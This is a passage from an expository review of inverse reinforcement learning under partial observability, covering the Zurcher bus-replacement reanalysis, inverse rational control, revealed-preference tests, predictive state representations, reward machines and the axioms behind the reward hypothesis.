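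Zurcher's choices now depend on mileage z and his belief b that the engine is good. The model keeps Rust's shocks, so his choices follow the softmax rule. A Bellman equation over mileage and beliefs gives the value of each action. In that equation, the logarithmic formula for a state's value before the shocks arrive replaces the maximum over future actions.

To fit the model, Chang and colleagues look for the parameters that make the records most probable. Apart from a constant for the initial beliefs, the log-likelihood is the sum over all buses and months of

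log Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, bₜ, aₜ) + log Pr(aₜ | zₜ, bₜ)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the next odometer reading, and the second how well it predicts Zurcher's decision. Nobody recorded the beliefs, but for any proposed set of parameters, Bayes' rule gives what they should have been at each step, based on the mileage and replacements up to then.

Chang and colleagues maximise the two parts in turn. They first choose the hidden process that best predicts mileage and calculate the beliefs it implies. They then hold both fixed and adjust the costs step by step to make Zurcher's decisions more probable, solving the Bellman equation again each time. They prove that the second stage approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help, though this point may not be the best fit overall.

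### What the records can identify

Without further assumptions, even unlimited data would not determine the rewards. Chang and colleagues prove that the rewards and the hidden process are identified if the observer already knows five things:

- the expert's initial belief
- the number of hidden states
- the discount factor
- the distribution of the private shocks
- the rewards for one reference action, such as replacing the engine

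An MDP needs the last three as well, so hiding the state adds only the first two. The argument starts with the observations, which determine the hidden process and therefore the expert's beliefs. The choices made at each belief then reveal differences in value between actions. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 1,

log Pr(a | z, b) − log Pr(a₀ | z, b) = Q(z, b, a) − Q(z, b, a₀)

where a₀ is the reference action. Knowing the rewards for a₀ turns these differences into actual values, and subtracting the expected future leaves the immediate reward at each belief. That reward is an average of the rewards in the good and bad states, weighted by the belief, so seeing it at different beliefs separates the two.

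Chang and colleagues claim that the first two periods of data are enough to determine the hidden process, except when the new belief would not depend on the old one. This claim looks too strong, because if the initial belief is evenly split between two states, swapping their labels throughout the model changes none of its predictions, no matter how many periods are observed. The bus model avoids this problem by assuming that every replacement engine is good.

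The initial belief matters less as the record gets longer. Two people who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence will move closer together. Chang and colleagues show that the range of possible estimates shrinks to the true answer as the record grows. In a simulation, the estimated process came within 0.1 of the truth after eight periods.

They also simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months each and hid the engine conditions and later beliefs from the estimation method. It estimated every probability to within 0.006 and the replacement cost at 9.231, close to the true value of 9.243. Rust's MDP fitted the same records much less well, with a log-likelihood of −301,750 against −262,973. It gave a single maintenance cost of 1.1, while the true costs were 0.2 for good engines and 1.2 for bad ones. The simulated managers were Bayesian by construction, so the test shows that the method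 works on Bayesian experts but not that Zurcher was one.

### The bus results

For their test on real data, Chang and colleagues used Rust's group 4, which consists of 37 GMC buses from 1975. Rust had assumed that each month's mileage was independent of the previous month's, but the records contain long runs of heavier or lighter use, which a persistent hidden state can explain.

| Estimate | Good engine | Bad engine |
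|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the same condition for another month | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| Chance of moving up one 2,500-mile band in a month | 0.335 | 0.757 |
| Chance of moving up two bands | 0.588 | 0.061 |
| Maintenance cost parameter (standard error) | 0.3 (0.3) | 1.3 (0.2) |

If Zurcher thought an engine equally likely to be good or bad, his probability that it was good would fall to 0.31 after a month in which the bus moved up one band, and rise to 0.91 if it moved up two. The cost estimates imply that, at 300,000 miles, a good engine costs about $28 a month and a bad one $120, in 1985 dollars.

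The log-likelihood rose from −4,495 in Rust's model to −3,819 in the new model, a gain of 676 points. Chang and colleagues call this a 17.7% improvement, dividing the gain by the new model's figure. Dividing by the earlier model's figure, as they do for the simulated buses, gives 15.0%. The gain is far too large for a few extra parameters to explain.

It is weaker evidence about how Zurcher made decisions. In a version of the data with wider mileage bands, Rust found that replacement decisions contributed about −164 to the log-likelihood. If the same is roughly true here, predicting every decision perfectly would account for less than a quarter of the gain, so most of the gain must come from predicting mileage better. An MDP with recent mileage in its state might also predict mileage better, but Chang and colleagues do not report fitting one to the bus records.

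The hidden state may also not be the condition of the engine. It was estimated to fit mileage rather than replacements, and Rust says older buses ran fewer miles because the company moved them to charter work and quieter routes. He was writing mainly about buses older than group 4, but similar changes could have affected the group 4 buses too. The estimates imply that a new engine turns bad after about 20 months on average, while the engines that Zurcher replaced in this group had lasted about 74 months.

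Chang and colleagues suggest that the company gave less work to buses whose engines it believed to be worse. If so, the low mileage resulted from the company's beliefs, and Zurcher would have learned little from it. His real beliefs presumably came from inspections, repairs and drivers' reports, which the model leaves out.

### Whether experts hold the right beliefs

The main objection to this view is that it assumes the expert has the right model of the world and calculates perfectly. Choi and Kim's observer works out what the expert ought to believe and assumes that she believes it. In Chang and colleagues' model, Zurcher updates his beliefs using the same probabilities that describe how mileage really behaves. Neither method allows for an expert with a wrong model, so both would infer unusual rewards from choices caused by mistaken beliefs.

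*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exact beliefs about the hidden state as taking too much computation to be practical, which is why many programs learn a summary of the history instead. A maintenance manager is therefore unlikely to do the full calculation in his head.

Defenders can reply that he doesn't have to. The tiger listener can choose perfectly by keeping count of the sounds, without having heard of Bayes' rule. An expert's habits only need to lead to the choices that someone with correct beliefs would make, and long practice with good feedback may bring them close. Rust makes a similar case for studying Zurcher rather than volunteers in a laboratory, who often have too little incentive and too little time to learn. Zurcher had more than 20 years' experience and good reason to care about his job. The company also rebuilt engines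 in its own shop, so he could presumably find out what had been wrong with the ones he replaced.

The reply is plausible for a stable setting, but the bus records provide little direct support for it. They do not show what Zurcher believed, and for group 4 it is not certain that he planned ahead, as the Bellman equation requires. Rust tested the alternative that Zurcher considered only the current month's costs, and rejected it with a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw data, found small coding errors and obtained 0.078. Rust's evidence of foresight was much stronger when he pooled groups 1 to 4 (p = 0.0035), but his own tests indicated that the groups differed too much to pool.

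## The view that an expert's beliefs must be inferred too

If Harold Zurcher misjudged how quickly engines go bad, he could have replaced them at the wrong time even though he was making the best choice given his beliefs. Some researchers therefore estimate the expert's beliefs about the world along with her rewards. The expert may be wrong about particular facts, about how the world changes or about how far to trust her senses, but she still takes the action that looks best to her. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call such behaviour rational rather than optimal. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, Xaq Pitkow, a neuroscientist who helped develop the approach, defined "rational" as "optimal but for the wrong model".

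The tiger problem shows how badly an observer can go wrong by not inferring the expert's beliefs. Suppose the sounds are right 85% of the time but the listener thinks they are right only 65% of the time. She will wait for a lead of five, which is the best policy if the sounds are as unreliable as she thinks, and she will then be 96% sure where the tiger is. An observer who assumes that she knows the true reliability will credit her with a belief of 0.9998 and will wonder why she was still listening at 0.999. If γ is 0.75 and the observer adjusts only the reward for meeting the tiger, that reward has to fall from −100 to about −4,500 before waiting for a lead of five becomes the best policy, so the observer will greatly overestimate how much she wants to avoid the tiger.

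### Beliefs and desires on the way to lunch

People routinely take each other's beliefs into account. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with short animations of a student looking for lunch. The campus has two parking spaces for food trucks and three trucks that might use them, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. A building hides the far space from the student's starting point. In one animation the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

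An observer who assumed that the student could see both spaces would have to call the detour a mistake, because nobody who knew what was there would walk past the truck they were going to choose. Baker and his colleagues' model instead considers every combination of starting belief b₀ and rewards R, and applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(b₀, R | actions) ∝ Pr(actions | b₀, R) × Pr(b₀, R)

Planning forwards gives the first factor on the right, which is the probability that a student with that belief and those rewards would take that walk. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that models of this kind, called inverse planning models, can closely match the beliefs and preferences that people attribute to others.

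Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added inconsistency over time. Their agents divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" agent does not foresee that its preferences will change as a reward gets closer, whereas a "sophisticated" agent does and may avoid temptation. The observer infers the agent's starting beliefs, rewards, discounting, type and softmax noise together.

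In one scene, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a doughnut shop, and the long one passes a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In the second explanation, the belief and the preference depend on each other. If she thought the noodle shop was open, the route is most likely when she also valued noodles highly. If she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about how much she valued noodles.

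Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of volunteers. In one experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a walk without being told what the walker knew. For each of the two walks, the model and the volunteers agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all the facts and had favoured the café before, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

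The third experiment is less convincing. Fifty volunteers saw three walks, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the volunteers agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so the volunteers' result is compatible with an even split. None of the experiments involved a real chooser whose preferences anyone could check, so they can't show whether the model or the volunteers were right. They show only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Evans and colleagues list finding a better yardstick as a priority.

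### Players who misjudge the physics

False beliefs about how actions change the world are harder to spot than false beliefs about opening hours, because they affect everything the expert does. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of a driver who skids on an icy road. The driver may want to stay on the road as much as anyone but wrongly expect the tyres to grip.

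Their method starts from tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. Under softmax choice with a temperature of 1, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

where the outer sum runs over next states, the inner sum over next actions, and T̂ is the transition function that the player has in mind. The usual method would put the real transition function here. Reddy and colleagues instead adjust T̂ until the player's recorded actions become as probable as possible. Once they know what the player expects each action to do, they can infer what she is trying to achieve on a new task.

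They tried this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task with known rewards. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game's. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that took each command, worked out what the player expected it to do, and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

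With this help the players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions much faster, making 84 a minute instead of 18. These results support the estimated physics, since an assistant with a poor idea of what the players expected would probably have got in their way. But the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help someone who understood gravity perfectly but couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

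### Inverse rational control

In Reddy and colleagues' model, the players see the state and misjudge only the effects of their actions. Inverse rational control combines wrong assumptions with a hidden state. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed it for studying animals, whose beliefs nobody can ask about. It works as follows:

1. The observer writes the task as a POMDP in which certain numbers can vary. These describe how the world changes, how reliable the senses are, and how much each reward or effort is worth. Together they form a list called θ.
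2. For each θ, a computer finds the best policy for a world in which θ is true. The result is a family of agents, each perfectly suited to a different world.
3. The observer gives each agent the real task and the expert's observations, and each agent updates its beliefs as though its own θ were correct.
4. The observer calculates how probable the expert's actions would have been if that agent had been choosing, by adding up log Pr(aₜ | bₜ, θ) over all time steps.
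5. The θ with the highest total is the estimate of the expert's assumptions and rewards, and the matching agent's beliefs are the estimate of what the expert believed at each moment.

Chang and colleagues also estimated a hidden process and the rewards together, but they fitted the process to the bus mileages and assumed that Zurcher knew it. In inverse rational control, the expert's beliefs about the process can differ from the real process, and her choices are the evidence for what she believes.

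Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light with five possible shades gives a noisy sign of whether any is there. The animal gains 1 for food, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button to open a box and 0.4 for walking between the boxes. It can also rest halfway between them and groom itself, which gains it 0.2 per step. Wu and colleagues gave the animal wrong assumptions about the boxes.

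| Chance per time step | True value | Animal's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Suppose the animal has just emptied box 1 and ignores the lights. For the next eight steps it overestimates the chance that food has returned. After that it underestimates the chance, because it also expects food to vanish sooner than it does. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true rates might see it press the button early and conclude that it hardly minds pressing.

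Wu and colleagues approximately recovered a simulated animal's assumptions and costs from 5,000 time steps of lights, locations, food and actions. A second simulated animal, which they built from these estimates, chose each action about as often as the first, divided its time between the three places in the same way, and left similar gaps between button presses. Two somewhat different sets of assumptions and costs can therefore produce much the same behaviour.

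### Catching fireflies

The other standard test is a virtual-reality task in which a firefly flashes briefly on the ground and the player must steer to where it was. The ground has no landmarks, only a changing texture that gives a sense of movement, so the player must track her position by estimating her speed. She earns a reward if she stops close enough.

Daptardar and colleagues began with a version in one dimension and with no observations after the flash. The agent's belief about its position is then a bell curve, and each push a changes the curve's mean μ and variance σ² by a simple rule:

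μ′ = μ + ga and σ²′ = σ² + σ₀²

The gain g is how far the agent thinks a push moves it, and σ₀² is the uncertainty that each step adds. Suppose the firefly is 10 metres away and each push really covers 1 metre, but the agent thinks it covers 0.8. The agent will stop after 12 or 13 pushes, two or three metres too far. An observer who assumed the agent knew the true gain might conclude that it liked to stop beyond the firefly.

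In the full task the agent steers freely in two dimensions, and solving a separate POMDP for every possible θ would take far too long. Daptardar and colleagues therefore trained a single neural network that takes both the belief and θ as input and learns a good policy for the whole family of POMDPs. Nobody can record what the agent sensed, so the 2019 method fills in the most likely sensation at each step. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a paper with the same title, instead averaged over 50 simulated sequences of sensations that could have accompanied the recorded path. Both methods closely recovered the assumptions of simulated agents. But those agents, like Chang and colleagues' simulated managers, were built to fit the model, so the results don't show whether any real animal fits it.

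The first studies that fitted models to real players report few numbers. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reported that the fitted model captured monkeys' behaviour. The estimates suggested that a monkey changes how much weight it gives to its senses when the controls behave unexpectedly, and that it values fireflies straight ahead more than those to the side. That preference would partly explain what looks like poor aim.

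Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted the model to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic players took more sharply curved paths to the same targets and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted model, this is because they make a different assumption about how far the joystick turns them and have a lower penalty for moving it. The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the groups on any single parameter was small compared with the uncertainty. The groups clearly differed only when Chen and colleagues looked for the combination of parameters that best separated them, and with eight parameters and 39 people, such a search will find some separation by chance. They do not report testing the combination on people whose data were not used to choose it.

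### When nobody knows what the expert saw

To use inverse rational control, the observer must decide in advance what kind of signals the expert receives. Economists have a more cautious method, revealed preference, which tests whether any utility function (their term for rewards) could account for the choices. In its original form, the expert is a shopper who knows everything relevant. If she buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she must like A at least as much. If she buys B on another day when A would have cost less, no utility function that increases when she gets more of everything fits both purchases.

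*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* presents Afriat's theorem, by which some utility function always fits a finite record without contradictory cycles of this kind. It also gives a way to construct a family of functions that fit, so the method returns a range of possible preferences, not a single best guess. The paper extends the question to an expert who chooses what to pay attention to, where the observer knows the true state but not what the expert noticed.

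One condition concerns the choices that such an expert makes with whatever she noticed. For every action a that she takes, and every alternative a′,

Σₛ Pr(s | a) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here u is her utility and Pr(s | a) is how often the state was s when she chose a. If the inequality failed, she could have done better by always taking a′ instead of a, with no extra information. Suppose the observer has no record of the sounds and knows only that a listener opened the safe door in 97% of rounds, whichever door was safe, and could have walked away with a payoff of 0. If the prize is worth 10 and opening the tiger's door is worth F, then 0.97 × 10 + 0.03F cannot be negative, so F cannot be lower than about −323.

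The listener's mistakes make this possible. An expert who saw the tiger would always open the other door, whether she rated meeting it at −100 or at minus a million. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for one-off choices between two options. The more uncertain the decisions are, the easier it is to identify how much worse the expert considers one kind of mistake than the other.

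A second condition is that a person could not earn more by swapping the attention she gives to different guesses. Suppose a volunteer guesses correctly 80% of the time when a correct guess pays £1, and 70% of the time when it pays £10. One guess of each kind earns her £7.80 on average. If she had swapped the attention she gave to the two guesses, she would have earned £8.70 for the same total effort. The effort of concentrating therefore cannot explain her results, so the observer can reject every combination of preferences and information in which she prefers £10 to £1 and allocates her attention sensibly.

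These tests allow the expert to notice anything, but they assume that she interprets it correctly. The inequality uses the true frequency of each state, so it assumes that her beliefs are right on average. A listener who wrongly thought the sounds were 99% reliable would open a door after hearing one, and would be right 85% of the time. The same calculation would imply that she rates the tiger at no worse than −57, even if she really rates it at −100. Revealed preference therefore deals with an expert whose information is unknown, while inverse rational control deals with one whose model is wrong. If both were allowed without restriction, the choices could rule out very little.

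### Whether the extra freedom explains too much

Critics can object to the whole approach on the grounds that if an observer may adjust the expert's beliefs, her rewards, her idea of how the world works and her trust in her senses, some combination will fit almost any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues met an extreme form of this problem. With only one task to learn from, they could explain a player's actions by assuming she expected every action to lead straight to the goal. They avoided this by using several tasks and by limiting how far the imagined physics could differ from the real physics.

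They also needed to know the rewards for those tasks. Their method can in principle work without this knowledge, but they found that the player's beliefs then usually became too hard to learn. In a simulated grid world, an older method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. This is a problem for preference inference, where the observer is trying to learn the rewards. Daptardar and colleagues concede that estimating both is in general an ill-posed problem, and formal results limit how far choices alone can separate them. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that it may turn out that "all of the irrationalities that we observe can be explained as rational". He was describing a prospect for research, but a critic could quote him as admitting that no evidence could count against the theory.

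In practice the models are much less flexible than that. Chen and colleagues' model has eight main parameters, and Reddy and colleagues used at most seven to describe the physics in continuous tasks. Models with so few parameters can fail to fit the observed behaviour, or fail to predict behaviour that the observer held back when fitting them. The second test is only useful if the rival explanations predict different things. The listener who distrusts her ears and the one who is terrified of tigers both wait for a lead of five, but they would act differently if each received a tip about the tiger's location from a source she knew to be right 98% of the time. Opening the other door would then be worth 7.8 to the first listener, who would open it, and about −80 to the second, who would go on listening.

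Neither of the firefly studies on real players reports a test on held-out behaviour. The closest to such a test is the *Lunar Lander* experiment, in which the physics estimated from people's unassisted play later helped the same people in assisted play.

Brain recordings offer another kind of evidence. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) extended inverse rational control to compare the beliefs it estimates with neural activity, and tried this on simulated agents. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow explains that if the estimated thoughts and brain activity change in parallel, the model is probably capturing something real. In *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex*, Lakshminarasimhan, Angelaki and colleagues found a signal that could be used for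 this comparison in monkeys doing the firefly task. Single neurons carried information about the distance to the hidden goal, and estimates decoded from many neurons together predicted how well the monkey did on individual trials.

Eye movements are easier to record and support the same conclusion. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye*, Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues found that people and monkeys keep their eyes on the place where the firefly was as they steer towards it, and that those who track it better also navigate better. If a player overshoots because she misjudges the joystick, her gaze should drift from the true location along with her belief, but if she prefers to stop further on, her gaze should stay on it. Checking beliefs this way leaves an observer with fewer possible explanations when inferring the rewards.

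## The view that preferences belong to histories

The tiger listener's rewards depend on where the tiger is, but her choices depend only on what she has heard and done. Some researchers conclude that an expert's preferences rank histories of actions and observations, and that a hidden state is at most a convenient way of calculating with them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe an agent that receives only a stream of observations, and point out that whatever it wants must show in how it steers that stream. On this view the history is what the expert cares about, whereas defenders of the MDP use it as a modelling device to make the process Markov.

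### Replacing hidden rewards

The view rests on an equivalence. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, define the reward of an action after a history h as the average of its rewards in the hidden states, weighted by the belief b that the history supports:

R(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) = E[R(s, a) | h]

Take any policy, good or bad. Its expected reward at time t is an average over everything that could happen, and one can work it out in two stages. The inner stage averages over the hidden states that could lie behind a given history and action, and the outer stage averages over histories and actions:

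E[R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[ E[R(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ] ]

The expert chooses aₜ from hₜ alone, perhaps with the toss of a coin, so her action carries no further information about the state. The inner average is therefore R(hₜ, aₜ). Adding up the discounted rewards over time gives

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ R(hₜ, aₜ)]

Every policy has the same expected return under both reward functions. In the tiger problem, someone could replace the rewards of 10 and −100 with −45, −6.5, 6.7 and 9.4 for opening the right-hand door at leads of zero to three. An expert with these rewards would make the same choices as the original listener, even under softmax choice, because each action has the same value after each history. The argument fails only if the expert acts on something that the history omits, as the doctors did when nobody recorded the blood pressure.

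### A better microphone

The equivalence holds for a fixed model, meaning fixed starting beliefs, transition probabilities and observation probabilities. Giving the listener a microphone that identifies the tiger's side 99% of the time instead of 85% would change the observation probabilities, and therefore the model.

| Lead of left sounds over right | Reward for opening the right-hand door, old ears | The same, new microphone |
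|---|---|---|
| 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | −6.5 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 9.99 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 10.00 |

Only the history-based rewards, not the state-based ones, need rewriting. With γ at 0.75, the best policy is now to open a door after a single sound, which is worth 12.97 from the start of a round. A listener who kept the old history rewards would still wait for a lead of two and earn 6.53, even if she knew exactly how often the new microphone was right.

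A history theorist can answer that this history stops too early. In the standard tiger problem the only observations are sounds, but a real listener would soon see either a prize or a tiger. If the rewards are 10 for seeing the prize and −100 for seeing the tiger, they belong to observations, and a better microphone doesn't change them. This answer works only when the expert eventually observes what she cares about. Whether people value facts they never observe is a separate dispute.

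### Predictions in place of hidden states

Full histories are too long to work with, so history theorists need a summary that doesn't refer to the hidden state. Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced one in 2002, the predictive state representation, which describes the present by the probabilities of future observations. It uses "tests", which are sequences of actions and observations, such as "listen and hear a sound on the left". A test's prediction is the probability of those observations if the expert takes those actions.

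The predictions for a few tests determine the predictions for all the others. Each test has some probability of succeeding from each hidden state, so it corresponds to a list of numbers with one entry per state. A core set is a largest set of tests in which no test's list is a weighted sum of the other lists. The prediction for any further test is then a weighted sum of the core predictions. A core set has no more tests than there are hidden states.

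The tiger problem has two hidden states and needs two core tests, hearing the left and hearing the right. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a single number p, the chance that the next sound comes from the left, is enough. After one sound from the left, p is 0.745. The reward for opening the right-hand door becomes

(1100p − 865) ÷ 7

which gives the familiar −6.5. The formula does not mention a tiger, but its constants come from the 85% reliability of the sounds, so the new microphone would change them too.

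Baisero and Amato show that a predictive representation can also be unable to express the reward. In their main example, a robot in a five-cell corridor earns 1 for picking up a load at one end, if it isn't already carrying one, and 1 for dropping the load at the other. It can sense which end it has reached but not whether it is carrying anything. Carrying a load doesn't affect anything the robot will sense later, so there are only five core tests for the ten hidden states, and the predictive representation merges "loaded" with "empty". The closest reward it can express is 0.5 at either end, whether or not the robot is loaded, and the best policy under that reward is to go to one end and stay there.

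They found the same flaw in 8 of 63 standard problems, including Heaven/Hell and a variant of the tiger problem. In the corridor, planning with the approximate rewards earned 0.6, compared with 1.2 for random moves and 4.5 for the best policy. Their repair, which adds predictions of reward to the predictions of observations, reproduced the original rewards exactly. But building it requires already knowing the rewards, so it is little use to an observer trying to infer them.

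### Rewards that depend on the past

The robot's history still shows whether it has visited the loading end since it last unloaded, information that the predictions lost. A reward machine stores this kind of fact. It is a small automaton with a fixed number of internal states. It receives a label for each event, moves between states accordingly and gives a reward that depends on its current state. For the robot, two states are enough, "empty" and "loaded".

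The usual teaching example is an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office if it has already collected coffee, and 0 otherwise. This reward cannot be expressed using location alone, but it can be expressed using location and the reward machine's state. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a machine with one state can express any Markov reward, and larger machines can express rewards that depend on which of finitely many regular expressions (patterns that a finite automaton can recognise) a history matches. No such machine can keep an unlimited count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds noisy rewards, which the original machines cannot represent.

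A machine can also serve as memory when the state is hidden. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, search for a machine that splits a partially observable problem into parts that need no further memory. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result from this line of work: if only finitely many beliefs are possible, some machine makes the latest observation and the machine's state together Markov. The result doesn't cover the tiger problem, where a listener who never opened a door could build up a lead of any size and so hold infinitely many beliefs. But the best listener never needs to count past two, so a machine with five states could track her.

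Saqur and colleagues use the idea to infer rewards. Their method learns the machine's structure from recorded behaviour, then estimates a reward for each combination of machine state and observation. They tested it in a simulated office with one simple task (reaching a location) and four sequential ones: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four places in order. Two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning learned only the simple task, while the new method learned all five. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the standard methods had no memory. The observer also gave every method labels such as "coffee" and "office", so it already knew which events might matter.

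Past sounds matter to the listener only as evidence about the tiger, but the coffee carrier would care about having fetched the coffee even if nothing were uncertain. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) describes in general how much of the past one must remember to apply such preferences. Two histories can be remembered as the same if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them under every plan for the future, and both conditions still hold whenever the same further step is added to both. Haskell proves that merging histories this way gives the smallest memory from which one can evaluate plans step by step. Under further conditions, the memory divides into a part for beliefs and a part for tastes. Without those conditions, the same memory can affect both and cannot be divided this way.

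### What the reward hypothesis requires

The reward hypothesis is Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for this to be true. They start with a person who ranks probability distributions over finite histories. The ranking makes no reference to the environment, which only determines which histories are possible. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

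- Completeness: she can compare any two distributions, even if she is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value matches her preferences. The reward for a step is then the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that came before.

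To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two prospects must multiply the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. The equation becomes

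u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

so the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The converse also holds. Preferences therefore have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean is available. The discount may vary from step to step, which makes the result more general than the usual fixed γ.

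The task of fetching coffee violates the fifth axiom. Without coffee, reaching the office is worth no more than standing in a corridor, so the difference in value is 0. After collecting coffee, the difference is 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor cannot give 1. Someone who dislikes variable totals also violates the axiom. If chance has just given her 0 or 1 and she can now choose 0 or 1, she may pick whichever brings the total to 1. In both cases, adding a record of the past to each step restores a Markov reward.

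Goals with a limit on average harm are harder to repair because they break independence. A fast route that exceeds the limit is unacceptable on its own, but it can become the better choice when a coin toss decides between it and a very safe option. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) earlier proved related results in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor answers unless the expert's preferences satisfy such axioms.

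The theorem gives the history view only limited support, because it assumes that goals concern the agent's own observations, and the proof works equally well for other kinds of step. Bowling and colleagues apply it to a designer who sees the hidden states of a POMDP, and obtain rewards for states and actions. The ranking in their framework also has to stay the same in every environment. The listener's ranking of "left, left, open the right-hand door" depends on the microphone, so her preferences fit the framework only if the history also includes what she finds behind the door.

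### States in decision theory

Decision theorists have had a similar argument about what people choose between. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state of the world as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". It can cover the past and the future, so it is much broader than a Markov state. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The person need not know which state is true, but she must be able to list the states and say what each act would lead to in each one. If she doesn't know what an act would do, Savage splits the states further until she does.

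In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Savage lists different consequences for throwing away a good egg and a rotten one, although the cook would never learn which it was. His theory therefore allows preferences about unobserved facts.

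Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life this way, and meant the theory for "small worlds" that leave out most distinctions. He admitted he could not say how to choose one. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians ignore the restriction. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats a small world as something people construct to make judgements, and an analysis based on it as an argument that may or may not convince. On Shafer's reading, the hidden states in a POMDP are part of the modeller's argument, and the expert need not have them in mind.

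Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, any of which a person can believe or want. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by the probability of each given that the proposition is true. For a listener who has heard one sound from the left, "I open the right-hand door" has a desirability of −6.5. This is the history-based reward, and it changes with her beliefs in the same way. But Jeffrey also lets her rank "I open the right-hand door and the tiger is behind it", which she values at −100 whichever microphone she uses.

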